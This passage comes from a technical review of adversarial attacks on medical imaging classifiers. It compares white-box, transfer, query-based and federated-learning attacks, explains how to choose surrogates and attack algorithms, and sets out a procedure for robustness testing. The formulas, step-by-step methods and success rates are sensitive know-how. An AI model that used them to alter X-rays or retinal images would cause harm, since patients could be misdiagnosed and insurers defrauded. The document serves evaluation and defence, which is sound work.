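The table gives some of their results for targeted attacks, which are meant to make the model assign every image to one chosen class. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the target model assigned to that class.

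| Target network and chosen class | Pattern from medical images | Pattern from ImageNet photographs | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, melanoma | 97.1% | 97.1% | 14.5% |
| VGG16, melanoma | 97.6% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| ResNet50, abnormal retinal blood vessels | 99.7% | 35.5% | 26.1% |
| Inception V3, normal chest X-ray | 99.3% | 97.6% | 55.7% |
| Inception V3, pneumonia | 97.8% | 60.0% | 45.0% |

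Across all 18 combinations of network and class, patterns from medical images succeeded on at least 97% of images. Patterns from ImageNet photographs succeeded on more than 90% in 12 of the 18. So an attacker with the weights can often succeed without medical images, although not reliably. The pneumonia result is weaker than it looks, because about half the X-rays would be in that class without any attack. Minagi and colleagues suggest that the result arose because the classifier already labelled about 80% of the ImageNet photographs as pneumonia, which left the algorithm few images to learn from.

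None of these figures is a transfer rate. Measuring one would mean computing the pattern on the public ImageNet network and then adding it to images given to the fine-tuned medical network. Minagi and colleagues plausibly argue that attackers who lack the weights might estimate them, since developers often start from the same few public networks, but their experiment did not test this.

#### Participants in federated learning

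In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to each hospital, each hospital trains it further on its own patients' data, and the server averages the results into a new model. The hospitals share model weights without sharing images. Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, simulated three hospitals, one of them malicious. The malicious hospital trains honestly, then uses the weights it has received and its own images to compute perturbations against the finished model.

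This is a white-box attack if the other hospitals all run the final shared model, because the attacker then has the target's exact weights. If each hospital trains its copy further, or the server adds noise for privacy to the copies it sends out, the attacker has a very close surrogate instead. Darzi and colleagues found that such noise made attacks less successful on the honest hospitals' models than on the attacker's own copy, but they did not consider it a reliable defence.

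With 40 steps of PGD, the attack changed the predicted label on 33% of images in a test on meningioma (a brain tumour), 64% in a test on glioma (another brain tumour) and 82% of tissue slides, averaged over the three hospitals. These rates are low for an attacker who has the model's weights. More steps would probably have raised them, because 20 steps gave only 28%, 52% and 61%. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the most a participant could achieve.

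The attacker never tampers with training, so checks for suspicious updates from a hospital would find nothing. Darzi and colleagues recommend small networks of trusted participants, which would reduce the number of people who hold the weights but would not change what each could do.

#### Users of products built on open weights

An outsider may also have most of a commercial product's weights without stealing anything, if the product is built on an open model. Google Research's *MedGemma* (2025) describes Google's MedGemma family of open medical models and the image encoder MedSigLIP as starting points for product development. As of 2026, anyone can download the MedGemma models and use them commercially, according to Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*.

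Suppose a vendor keeps the encoder unchanged and trains only a small output layer on top. An attacker can then compute gradients through nearly the whole product and try to distort the encoder's features without knowing the output layer. If the vendor also fine-tunes the encoder, the attack becomes a transfer attack, but the attacker's surrogate shares the target's starting weights, which should still help a good deal.

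It is hard to tell how many diagnostic products are built on open weights. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* notes that the model's weights are not a finished clinical product, and that using them for direct diagnosis requires approval as a medical device. Vendors may be permitted to build on open weights, but a particular vendor may not have done so. Anyone who tests a product should ask the vendor, because an ordinary outsider could move from the bottom of the list of attacker knowledge almost to the top if the product uses open weights.

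### Attacks that use the target's answers

An attacker with query access can estimate the gradient instead of computing it. If the target returns a probability, the attacker can work out the loss, change one pixel value slightly in each direction, and see how the loss responds:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at pixel value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is a small number. This takes two queries per value, so a single gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image would need about 300,000 queries. Practical attacks need far fewer because they change many pixels at once and estimate the gradient only roughly.

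Some products return only a label. Small changes to the image usually leave that label the same, so the attacker can't use them to estimate a gradient. The attacker can instead measure how far the image must move in a given direction before the label changes, and search for directions where that distance is short. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) developed attacks for settings with limited queries, incomplete outputs, or only labels. They also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image classifier.

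Later methods need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) reports that a label-only attack on six classifiers of everyday photographs succeeded on about 90% of images within 1,000 queries. With more queries allowed, one version succeeded on over 99% of images and needed fewer than 800 queries on average.

Those tests ran on the researchers' own computers, where nothing limits or inspects the queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu (2025) attacked cloud services directly and found the attacks less effective than published rates suggest. Wu attributes the difference to several common testing mistakes. A hospital system might be even harder to attack, because a thousand nearly identical X-rays of one patient would be conspicuous if anyone checked the logs, though this is a guess about how hospitals monitor these systems.

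Reporting only white-box and transfer results can make keeping the weights secret look much more protective than it is, because a query attack may succeed far more often than a transfer attack. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 100% of images, a transfer attack on 40% and a query attack on 90%. The transfer gap is 60 points, but an outsider who can send queries loses only 10 points by not having the weights.

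An attacker can also combine queries with transfer. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes an experiment by Papernot and colleagues, who sent inputs to a target, used its answers as training labels for a surrogate, and then attacked the surrogate. More than 84% of the resulting images misled the target. The final step is an ordinary transfer attack, but building the surrogate requires queries, so a study that uses this method should report the number of queries next to the transfer rate.

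### What papers mean by "black-box" and "grey-box"

Published papers do not label these access levels consistently. For example, later papers use three names for the transfer test by Finlayson and colleagues. Bortsova and colleagues call it black-box, Ghamizi and colleagues call it grey-box, and Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, call it no-box because the attacker sends no queries.

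The confusion has continued in more recent work. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a radiology paper, defines black-box attacks as attacks transferred from another model.

| Source | "Grey-box" | "Black-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Bortsova and colleagues | – | Any attack without full access to the target, with or without queries |
| Ghamizi and colleagues | The attacker has the target's dataset | The attacker has no knowledge of the target |
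| Dong and colleagues | The attacker trains an image generator with the target's gradients, then runs it without them | The attacker uses the target's answers to queries |
| Darzi and colleagues | – | The attacker lacks the model but can send it inputs and see the outputs |
| Ghosh and colleagues | – | The attacker can use the target only through its programming interface, and builds the attack on public models |
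| *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* | – | The attack comes from another model, without the target's parameters |

The "grey-box" column is the more misleading one. Dong and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has the target's weights only while training the generator, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues use it for one who never has them. Someone who compares two grey-box success rates could easily be comparing what is effectively a white-box attack with a transfer attack.

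Dong and colleagues list nearly 60 studies of attacks on medical imaging models. By their labels, more than half tested only white-box attacks, which assume the attacker has the most access. Another 17 included attacks that used neither queries nor the target model's weights, and six used queries.

### Worst case or likely attacker

Researchers disagree about whether the emphasis on white-box attacks is a mistake. Carlini and colleagues defend it, at least for testing defences, by appealing to Kerckhoffs's principle. This nineteenth-century rule of cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as an encryption key. A model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those who know less, but resisting outsiders does not guarantee that it will resist someone who obtains its weights.

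White-box attacks can also reveal something about a model's reliability, even if no criminal ever uses them. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find one, and a white-box attack is the most direct way to search.

A white-box success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack might make more images fail. This matters most when a defence causes gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to adapt their attacks to the defence being tested, and they consider tests with unadapted attacks to be of very limited use.

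Both Bortsova and colleagues and Ghamizi and colleagues think that transfer results describe deployed systems better than white-box results do. Ghamizi and colleagues consider it unrealistic that an attacker would have a particular hospital's model and dataset. Bortsova and colleagues add that white-box results can mislead. An earlier white-box study had concluded that medical classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs, because much smaller perturbations were enough. But in the transfer tests by Bortsova and colleagues, the perturbations became visible before the attacks became highly effective. An attacker who needs a person to overlook the change would therefore have a harder task than the white-box figures imply.

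Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, go further and doubt that attackers use these methods much. They argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that research should account for cost. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and among the rest they found tricks known for decades.

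This evidence is useful, but it comes mainly from phishing and spam, where defenders can study thousands of attempts. A subtly altered X-ray might go unnoticed, so the absence of such cases from an incident database is weak evidence that nobody has tried. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues end their conference slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and so adds no independent evidence.

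Attacks on hospitals are common, but those on record are mostly not adversarial attacks on models. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that radiology departments have become particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* reports that US healthcare breaches exposed nearly 50 million patient records in 2022, often including imaging data. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on unprotected servers in 67 countries. Stolen images would help an attacker train a surrogate. There seems to be much less public evidence that anyone has stolen a diagnostic model's weights.

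Advocates of white-box testing rightly point out that low transfer rates show only that the tested attacks failed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works. One surrogate may fail where another would succeed, as happened to the brain tumour network Dilation3, and a transfer test without queries doesn't cover an attacker who can query the target model.

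One argument against relying on white-box results is that they often fail to distinguish one product from another. If white-box PGD reduces every undefended product to 0% accuracy, as it did the three classifiers of Finlayson and colleagues, a hospital choosing between such products would not learn which is hardest for an outsider to attack, or whether protecting the model file is worth the money. Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a defence still has value if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

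Much of this dispute is about the purpose of the test, which Carlini and colleagues themselves say should shape its method. Their case for white-box testing is very strong when someone claims that a defence works, because a failed transfer attack is poor support for that claim. It is weaker for a hospital that wants to know how exposed an ordinary product is. The hospital needs a transfer result for the attackers it expects, and a query result if outsiders can send queries. It also needs the white-box result, which shows how much would change if the weights leaked. In *Attacks That Matter*, a talk given two years after the guidance on white-box testing, Carlini (2021) encourages researchers to study real systems where the attacker has few queries and does not know the architecture or how the system processes images.

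### Whether to withhold design details

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of systems for clinical use make their models harder to copy closely, since a closer copy may make a better surrogate. They advise limiting what is published about the architecture, starting weights and training data, including the names of public datasets and details of the patients and scanners. They also suggest using fewer standard components, if performance does not suffer much. They would not keep the evaluation methods or data secret, because outsiders need those to judge whether the system is safe.

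A defence that depends on keeping something secret from the attacker is open to the objection that it is security through obscurity, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against. Carlini and colleagues say a defence may rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

A model's design is hard to change if it leaks, and keeping it secret gives limited protection. A vendor can change an encryption key in seconds, but replacing an architecture or a training set means training and validating a new model, and perhaps seeking approval again. An attacker can also learn a good deal about how a model behaves by querying it and training a surrogate on the answers, without knowing the real design. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the architecture may be easy to guess as well.

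Bortsova and colleagues recommend withholding design details only as a complement to explicit defences. Their experiments support this use, since attacks usually transferred less well when the surrogate's data or architecture differed from the target's. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should not rely on the design staying secret, but need not publish all of it. A vendor can therefore reasonably keep some details private, as long as it tests the product as if the attacker knew them. Secrecy gives no protection against the vendor's own staff or a federated-learning participant, who already have the details.

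Details of the patients and scanners in the training data help a hospital judge whether a model suits its own patients, so the advice to withhold them seems hard to justify for a clinical product. Secrecy about the design also makes independent tests less informative. Researchers who don't know the design will tend to build poorer surrogates and report lower transfer rates, which readers could mistake for evidence that the product is robust.

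## Choosing the surrogate models

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much the choice of surrogate alone can change a transfer result. One of their targets, a DenseNet-121, ranked retinal photographs by disease with an AUROC of 0.93. They attacked it with PGD perturbations from four surrogates trained on the same photographs as the target. Perturbations from one surrogate reduced the AUROC to 0.00, a fully reversed ranking, while those from another left it at 0.90. A study that used only one of these surrogates could have found the target either highly vulnerable to transfer attacks or barely affected by them.

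### The experiment on retinal photographs

The photographs came from a public collection of 88,702 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions. Bortsova and colleagues kept 10,644 for testing and divided the rest into two halves of about 39,000 each, with no patient in both. The networks had to distinguish diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer from milder disease or none.

The study used two convolutional architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and others started from random weights. Every attack had a budget of ε = 0.02 on intensities from −1 to 1. Each figure in the table is the mean AUROC of four results, from FGSM and PGD attacks on a target of each architecture. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

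| Difference between surrogate and target | Pretrained target | Randomly initialised target |
|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Training run only | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Architecture and pretraining | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Patients | – | 0.56 |
| Patients, and half as many images | – | 0.75 |
| Architecture and patients | – | 0.66 |
| Architecture, patients, and half as many images | – | 0.80 |

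For the targets pretrained on ImageNet, the surrogate's pretraining mattered much more than its architecture. Attacks from a DenseNet-121 with random starting weights had almost no effect on the pretrained DenseNet-121, leaving it at 0.90, whereas attacks from a pretrained Inception-v3 brought it down to 0.16.

Pretraining seems to increase transfer when both the surrogate and the target have it. Randomly initialised surrogates did much less damage to pretrained targets than to randomly initialised ones (0.80 against 0.44 with the same architecture), so pretraining did not simply make the targets more fragile. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks of one architecture become similar because they start from identical weights, and that pretrained networks of any architecture may keep features learned from ImageNet. Identical weights cannot explain why transfer also increased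 between architectures, so the retained features are probably part of the cause. The effect was smaller on chest X-rays and mostly reversed on pathology slides.

Finlayson and colleagues gave their target and surrogate the same architecture and pretraining, the combination in this table that most favors an attacker. Their retinal result, an AUROC of 0.002 after transfer, agrees well with the 0.00 here, but it does not reliably indicate how a less closely matched surrogate would perform.

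Bortsova and colleagues tested the effect of the training data using only randomly initialised networks. Training the surrogate on the other half of the patients raised the AUROC after the attack from 0.44 to 0.56, about as much as changing the architecture did. Making both changes raised it to 0.66, so the two effects roughly add up. Also halving the number of images weakened the attack much further, raising the AUROC to 0.75 with the target's architecture and 0.80 with the other one.

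These averages hide a large difference between the architectures (reported in the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues). When the surrogate and target were both Inception-v3, training the surrogate on other patients raised the target's AUROC from 0.29 to 0.54 with FGSM and from 0.51 to 0.74 with PGD. When both were DenseNet-121, the AUROC barely changed (0.45 both times with FGSM, 0.53 and 0.51 with PGD), so the whole average effect comes from Inception-v3. This could be a real property of that architecture or the result of an unlucky training run, since the study had only one Inception-v3 surrogate trained on the other patients, and its attacks also transferred worse to DenseNet-121.

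Both halves were also random samples of one collection. An outside attacker's images would usually come from other hospitals, with different cameras and patients, so training on different data may weaken real attacks more than it did here.

Training on a small private dataset may give a hospital's model little protection against transfer attacks. Bortsova and colleagues tested a similar case by training targets on only 3,906 photographs and surrogates on about 39,000 photographs of other patients. Attacks from pretrained surrogates reduced the AUROC of pretrained targets from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, and to 0.45 when they did not. Randomly initialised targets hardly changed (0.61 before the attack, 0.60 after), probably because they had learned so little. An AUROC of 0.61 is not far from guessing and is too low for deployment.

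Bortsova and colleagues ran no white-box attacks, so their results measure how much transfer varies but not the transfer gap. There was no gap in AUROC for pretrained surrogates that shared the target's architecture, because they had already reduced it to 0, and a white-box attack could not have lowered it further. For the randomly initialised targets, AUROC under transfer attack was 0.44. A white-box attack might have lowered it to 0.40 or to 0.00, so the gap could be negligible or large.

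### Luck in a single training run

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested how much transfer depends on the random starting weights alone. They trained 102 networks with one architecture on CIFAR-10, used two as surrogates and attacked the other 100. They built 10,000 perturbations from each surrogate, pairing them across the two surrogates by attack settings. The two surrogates gave the same result in 80% of comparisons, largely because many perturbations fooled no target. Excluding those perturbations reduced agreement to 27%.

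This result probably overstates the problem for a typical PGD test. The attack ends very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a tiny difference between two networks can decide the outcome. The result also concerns individual images, and two surrogates can fool a target on different images while having the same overall success rate. It is still a good reason not to judge a type of surrogate by one trained network.

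Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer attacks are of little use to attackers who cannot risk a failure, because the attackers cannot tell in advance which images will work. That seems right for a single high-stakes attempt, but it is less convincing for someone who submits many altered images to an insurer and needs only some to succeed.

### Choosing by a similarity score

Cox and Bunzel propose choosing surrogates by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two networks represent the same images. To calculate it, the tester feeds *n* images to both networks and records the activations (internal outputs) of one layer in each. For each network, the tester then makes an *n* × *n* table of how similar the activations are for every pair of images, and centres the table to remove its average level. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

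$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^{2}}}$$

Here $\tilde K_{ij}$ is the centred similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in the target's layer, and $\tilde L_{ij}$ is the same for the surrogate's layer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the same images are similar to each other in both layers, even if the layers have different numbers of units. Averaging over pairs of layers gives one score for the two networks.

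Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two surrogates, including at least one that is very similar to the target and at least one that is not. They suggest similarity thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35, respectively. They include a dissimilar surrogate because similar surrogates may lead to much the same attacks, so a second one adds little to the test. They propose only a framework, with no experiments on medical images or any others, and advise testers to adjust the thresholds to their own field.

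The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 general-purpose convolutional networks. The scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, so very few pairs would pass a threshold of 0.55. The scores may be low partly because the average includes comparisons between early and late layers, so even two identical networks would score below 1.

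Attacks did not reliably transfer better between more similar networks. Klause and Bunzel found signs of a correlation for some architectures, such as AlexNet and DenseNet, but none for ResNets. MNASNet was the network most similar to SqueezeNet, yet black-box attacks transferred between the two at one of the lowest rates.

They also trained a decision tree to predict transfer success from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For FGSM and PGD combined, the attacks that most medical studies use, the tree was less accurate than always guessing the average success rate, although it was more accurate than this baseline for targeted FGSM alone. It did far better on some other attacks, with up to 96% of predictions within one percentage point of the actual rate. Those attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate on every network, which made prediction easier, but the tree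 was less accurate on a wider group of attacks with similarly steady rates.

This is weak support for choosing medical surrogates by CKA alone. Computing CKA also requires the target's internal activations, so a developer can use it but an outside tester without the weights can't.

Gradient alignment is probably a better measure for a tester who has the weights, because it compares the directions the attack follows. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that transfer success correlated strongly with gradient similarity and with the smoothness of the surrogate, meaning how little its gradient changes around the image. Both predicted transfer success better than the surrogate's accuracy did. At larger budgets, similarity at the starting image was less informative on its own, because the attack moves further from the point where the two gradients agree.

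### Matching the target's robustness training

Adversarial training (training on attacked images) also changes which surrogates work. The table compares results from two studies of everyday photographs. The figures from *RobustBlack* are success rates for the GHOST transfer attack at ε = 4/255. The figures from *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) are the share of images the target misclassified at ε = 16/255, including any it would have misclassified without an attack. In both studies, higher figures mean a stronger attack.

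| Study | Surrogate's training | Undefended target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustBlack* | Ordinary | 49.4% | 0.5% |
| | Adversarial | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| Awad and colleagues | Ordinary | 67.1% | 51.9% |
| | Adversarial | 73.4% | 86.8% |

Both studies found that adversarially trained surrogates work better against adversarially trained targets. *RobustBlack* reports an advantage of about 6 percentage points, averaged over several attacks. It also reports that the gradients of these targets aligned better with those of adversarially trained surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. A defended classifier can therefore look almost immune if the tester uses only ordinary surrogates.

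The studies disagree about which surrogates work better against undefended targets. In *RobustBlack*, ordinary surrogates outperformed adversarially trained ones by 35 points on average, while Awad and colleagues found them slightly worse. The strength of the adversarial training may explain the difference. Awad and colleagues trained their networks on perturbations of only 2 grey levels out of 255, and *RobustBlack* used a much more robust surrogate. Light adversarial training may make a network rely more on features that ordinary networks also use, while heavy training makes it share fewer of their weaknesses. This explanation is uncertain because the attacks and budgets also differed.

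When choosing a surrogate, robustness training can matter more than architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that attacks transferred poorly between networks of the same architecture when only one was robust, and better between robust networks of different architectures. They also tested purifiers, which try to clean an image before the classifier sees it. Attacks built through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against systems with other purifiers, at ε = 4/255. The surrogate and target systems used the same classifier, so this result shows that changing the purifier gives little protection when the attacker has the target's classifier. An attacker who also had to replace the classifier would probably succeed less often.

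None of these experiments used medical images. Until someone repeats them on diagnostic classifiers, a tester should try both kinds of surrogate, especially if the target has any defence.

### A procedure for the test

The following steps would make a transfer result much easier to interpret.

1. List what each surrogate shares with the target: patients, hospitals, number of images, preprocessing, image augmentation, architecture, starting weights, loss function, regularisation and adversarial training. Bortsova and colleagues recommend looking beyond the three factors they varied, because other shared settings may also make two networks similar.
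2. Mark the items that the assumed attacker would know or have. A former employee might have nearly all of them, and an outsider might have only public starting weights and a public dataset.
3. Train the closest surrogate possible, which differs from the target only in its random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Then change one item at a time.
4. Train at least one distant surrogate, which lacks everything the attacker would lack. Single changes cannot replace this test, because their effects do not always add up. For the pretrained retinal targets, changing the architecture raised the AUROC by 0.24 and changing the pretraining raised it by 0.80, but both together raised it by only 0.86.
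5. Repeat the training of every surrogate with several seeds. Three is a reasonable minimum, with more if the results disagree. A test of one finished product can keep the target fixed, but a claim about an architecture in general requires retraining the target too.
6. Run a white-box attack on the target with the same algorithm, images and budget. This needs no additional training, and it gives a transfer gap for every surrogate.

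If training all these networks isn't practical, it seems better to test fewer single design changes than to drop the repeated seeds. Without repeats, a tester can't tell the effect of a design choice from random variation between training runs.

If the assumed attacker could train or download more than one network, the tester should include an attack that combines several surrogates. The target must not be one of them. Curl and colleagues report 92.3% transfer success for an attack that combined the gradients of several networks, against about 81% for attacks built on single networks. But the combination apparently included every network in the target's family, and therefore the target itself. That would make the attack partly white-box, and would explain why its white-box success was only about one point higher than its transfer success.

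The report should give the result for every surrogate and seed, or at least the range and the strongest result for each type of surrogate. In the PGD test on the pretrained DenseNet-121, attacks from the four surrogates left the model with AUROCs of 0.00, 0.16, 0.86 and 0.90. The average of 0.48 suggests a classifier reduced to guessing, but none of the four attacks had that effect. An attacker with a well-matched surrogate could reach 0.00, and the range shows how much the attack depends on that match. With many surrogates, the strongest result will be partly luck, so the tester should pick the strongest surrogate on one set of images and report its success on another.

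## Choosing the attack and the size of the perturbation

A transfer attack can be weak even when the surrogate is well matched, because some algorithms fool the surrogate almost every time but produce perturbations that hardly affect any other network. For example, in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort dermoscopy images of skin lesions into ten classes, then attacked them with perturbations computed on independently trained networks. The table shows the results for MobileNet, a small convolutional network that classified 80% of clean images correctly.

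| Surrogate | Accuracy after FGSM | Accuracy after DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 33.5% | 72.6% |
| Inception V4 | 27.5% | 73.1% |
| Another MobileNet | 21.3% | 67.2% |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the surrogate's prediction. At each step, it finds the wrong class with the nearest decision boundary and moves the image towards that boundary.

The original results table does not label its axes, so it is easy to misread. The rows must be the targets, because MobileNet's row averages 56.4%, the same average accuracy under attack that Paschali and colleagues give for MobileNet. Someone who took the columns for the targets would think MobileNet kept up to 57% accuracy under FGSM.

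### Attacks that stop at the surrogate's boundary

DeepFool is considered a strong white-box attack because it changes the image so little, but it transfers poorly because it stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary. In the digit experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, such an attack would have had to go about 20% further to cover the average distance between the two networks' boundaries.

Some attacks have a setting for going further. The Carlini–Wagner attack changes the image to lower this quantity:

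$$\max\Big(z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the surrogate's raw score for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. The difference turns negative once the surrogate scores a wrong class above the correct one, and the quantity stops falling when that class leads by κ. With κ = 0, moving further past the decision boundary does not lower the quantity. Weak transfer from a Carlini–Wagner attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports κ.

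Some of the difference between DeepFool and FGSM on MobileNet is probably due to perturbation size alone. Paschali and colleagues do not state their ε for FGSM, and DeepFool has no fixed budget, so the two attacks almost certainly changed the images by different amounts. As a control, they added Gaussian noise, matched to the adversarial images by structural similarity (SSIM, a score for how alike two images look). The noise reduced MobileNet's accuracy to 64.7%, lower than any of the DeepFool results. The noise may have matched the FGSM images better than the DeepFool ones, but nothing in these results suggests that transferred DeepFool did more harm than noise.

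### Attacks designed to transfer

PGD continues past the decision boundary, but its later steps can tailor the perturbation to the surrogate. *Image classification adversarial attack with improved resizing transformation and ensemble models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely and does badly on new ones. The remedies for the two problems are also similar.

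One remedy is momentum. The attack keeps a running total of its gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta', x^{t}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta', x^{t}, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The factor μ sets how much of the total carries over to the next step, and the division gives every step's gradient the same overall weight. If a pixel's gradient is positive for seven steps and negative at the eighth, the total will usually stay positive. An irregularity at a single point on the surrogate's loss surface therefore has less influence on the attack.

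Input variation changes the image before each gradient calculation, for example by randomly resizing it and padding it back to its original size. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the image. An ensemble attack combines the outputs of several surrogates and follows the gradient of their joint loss, so it gains less from a weakness found in only one of them.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares these methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. Each figure below is the share of images misclassified, averaged over the networks in that group. Every attack used ResNet-50 as a surrogate, and the ensemble attack also used the three other convolutional networks.

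| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps, momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Ten steps, momentum, random resizing | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Ten steps, momentum, four surrogates | 99.4% | (used as surrogates) | 54.4% |
| OPS (many random transformations) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

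All the iterative attacks look equally good on the surrogate, while their success on the other convolutional networks ranges from 29% to 99%.

The benchmark doesn't report white-box success separately for those three networks, but the ensemble attack, which used their gradients along with ResNet-50's, fooled each of them on at least 99.5% of images. White-box success on them must therefore be nearly 100%. For the same targets and budget, the transfer gap would then be about 70 percentage points with plain iteration, 50 with momentum, 35 with momentum and resizing, and 1 with OPS.

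More steps can still help when the surrogate resembles the target, as in the CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues. In *RobustBlack*, where the surrogate was a wider network from the same family as the target, running the momentum attack for five times as many steps raised its success on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 88.8% to 93.8%.

Resizing can also lower transfer success. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) added it to a momentum attack and averaged the results over four ImageNet targets. Success rose from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but fell from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one. They tentatively suggest that resizing misdirects the gradient for every surrogate but also averages out gradient noise, of which adversarially trained networks have little. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, resizing raised success with the ordinary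 surrogate by at most about 4 points. Anyone who uses an adversarially trained surrogate should run the attack both with and without resizing.

#### Medical studies that transferred only plain attacks

Finlayson and colleagues used plain PGD for their transfer test on whole images. Deem and colleagues used plain FGSM and PGD, as did Bortsova and colleagues. The transfer gap may be overstated where such attacks left much of the target's accuracy intact, as on dermoscopy in 2018, because a capable attacker could use the better methods, whose code is public. The gap cannot be overstated by much where plain PGD already transferred almost completely, as on retinal photographs.

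There is some medical evidence that this matters. LatAtk, the lesion-focused attack described earlier, transferred far better than plain PGD on skin images. But the size of the improvement on ImageNet is a poor guide to what a medical study would find, because the ImageNet tests used ε = 16/255, about six times the ε that Bortsova and colleagues mostly used.

A reasonable minimum would be plain PGD, PGD with momentum and resizing, and an ensemble attack if the assumed attacker could train several surrogates. The tester should also run each single-surrogate method on the target's own weights. The report should then compare the best white-box result with the best transfer result, because an attacker would use whichever method works best with the access available.

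### Putting budgets on one scale

If intensities run from $a$ to $b$, the conversion from ε to grey levels of an ordinary 8-bit image is:

$$\text{grey levels} = \frac{255\,\varepsilon}{b-a}$$

| ε as printed | Intensity scale | Largest change, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1 to 1 | 2.55 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 1 | 5.1 |
| 0.03 | 0 to 1 | 7.65 |
| 16/255 | 0 to 1 | 16 |
| 1/255 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

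The last row shows a budget written as a fraction of 255, which is often misread. The numerator is the number of grey levels only when images are scaled from 0 to 1. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* describes images scaled from −1 to 1 and budgets such as 1/255, which could mean one grey level or half of one. Curl and colleagues also scaled their images from −1 to 1, so their budgets are ambiguous in the same way.

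Many networks use another kind of scaling, which subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation σ. If the attack applies ε after that step, the change on the 0-to-1 scale is σε. With the usual ImageNet σ of about 0.225, an ε of 0.02 allows a change of only about 1.1 grey levels.

Very small perturbations can also be lost when the attacker saves the image, because an 8-bit file stores whole grey levels and rounds away any change of less than half a level. In the white-box tests just mentioned, PGD at ε = 0.3/255 reduced a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0.56%. On either reading of the scale, that change is too small to survive in an 8-bit file at the network's input size, so an attacker who has to submit such a file could not use it. The result is still good evidence that the classifier is sensitive to small changes.

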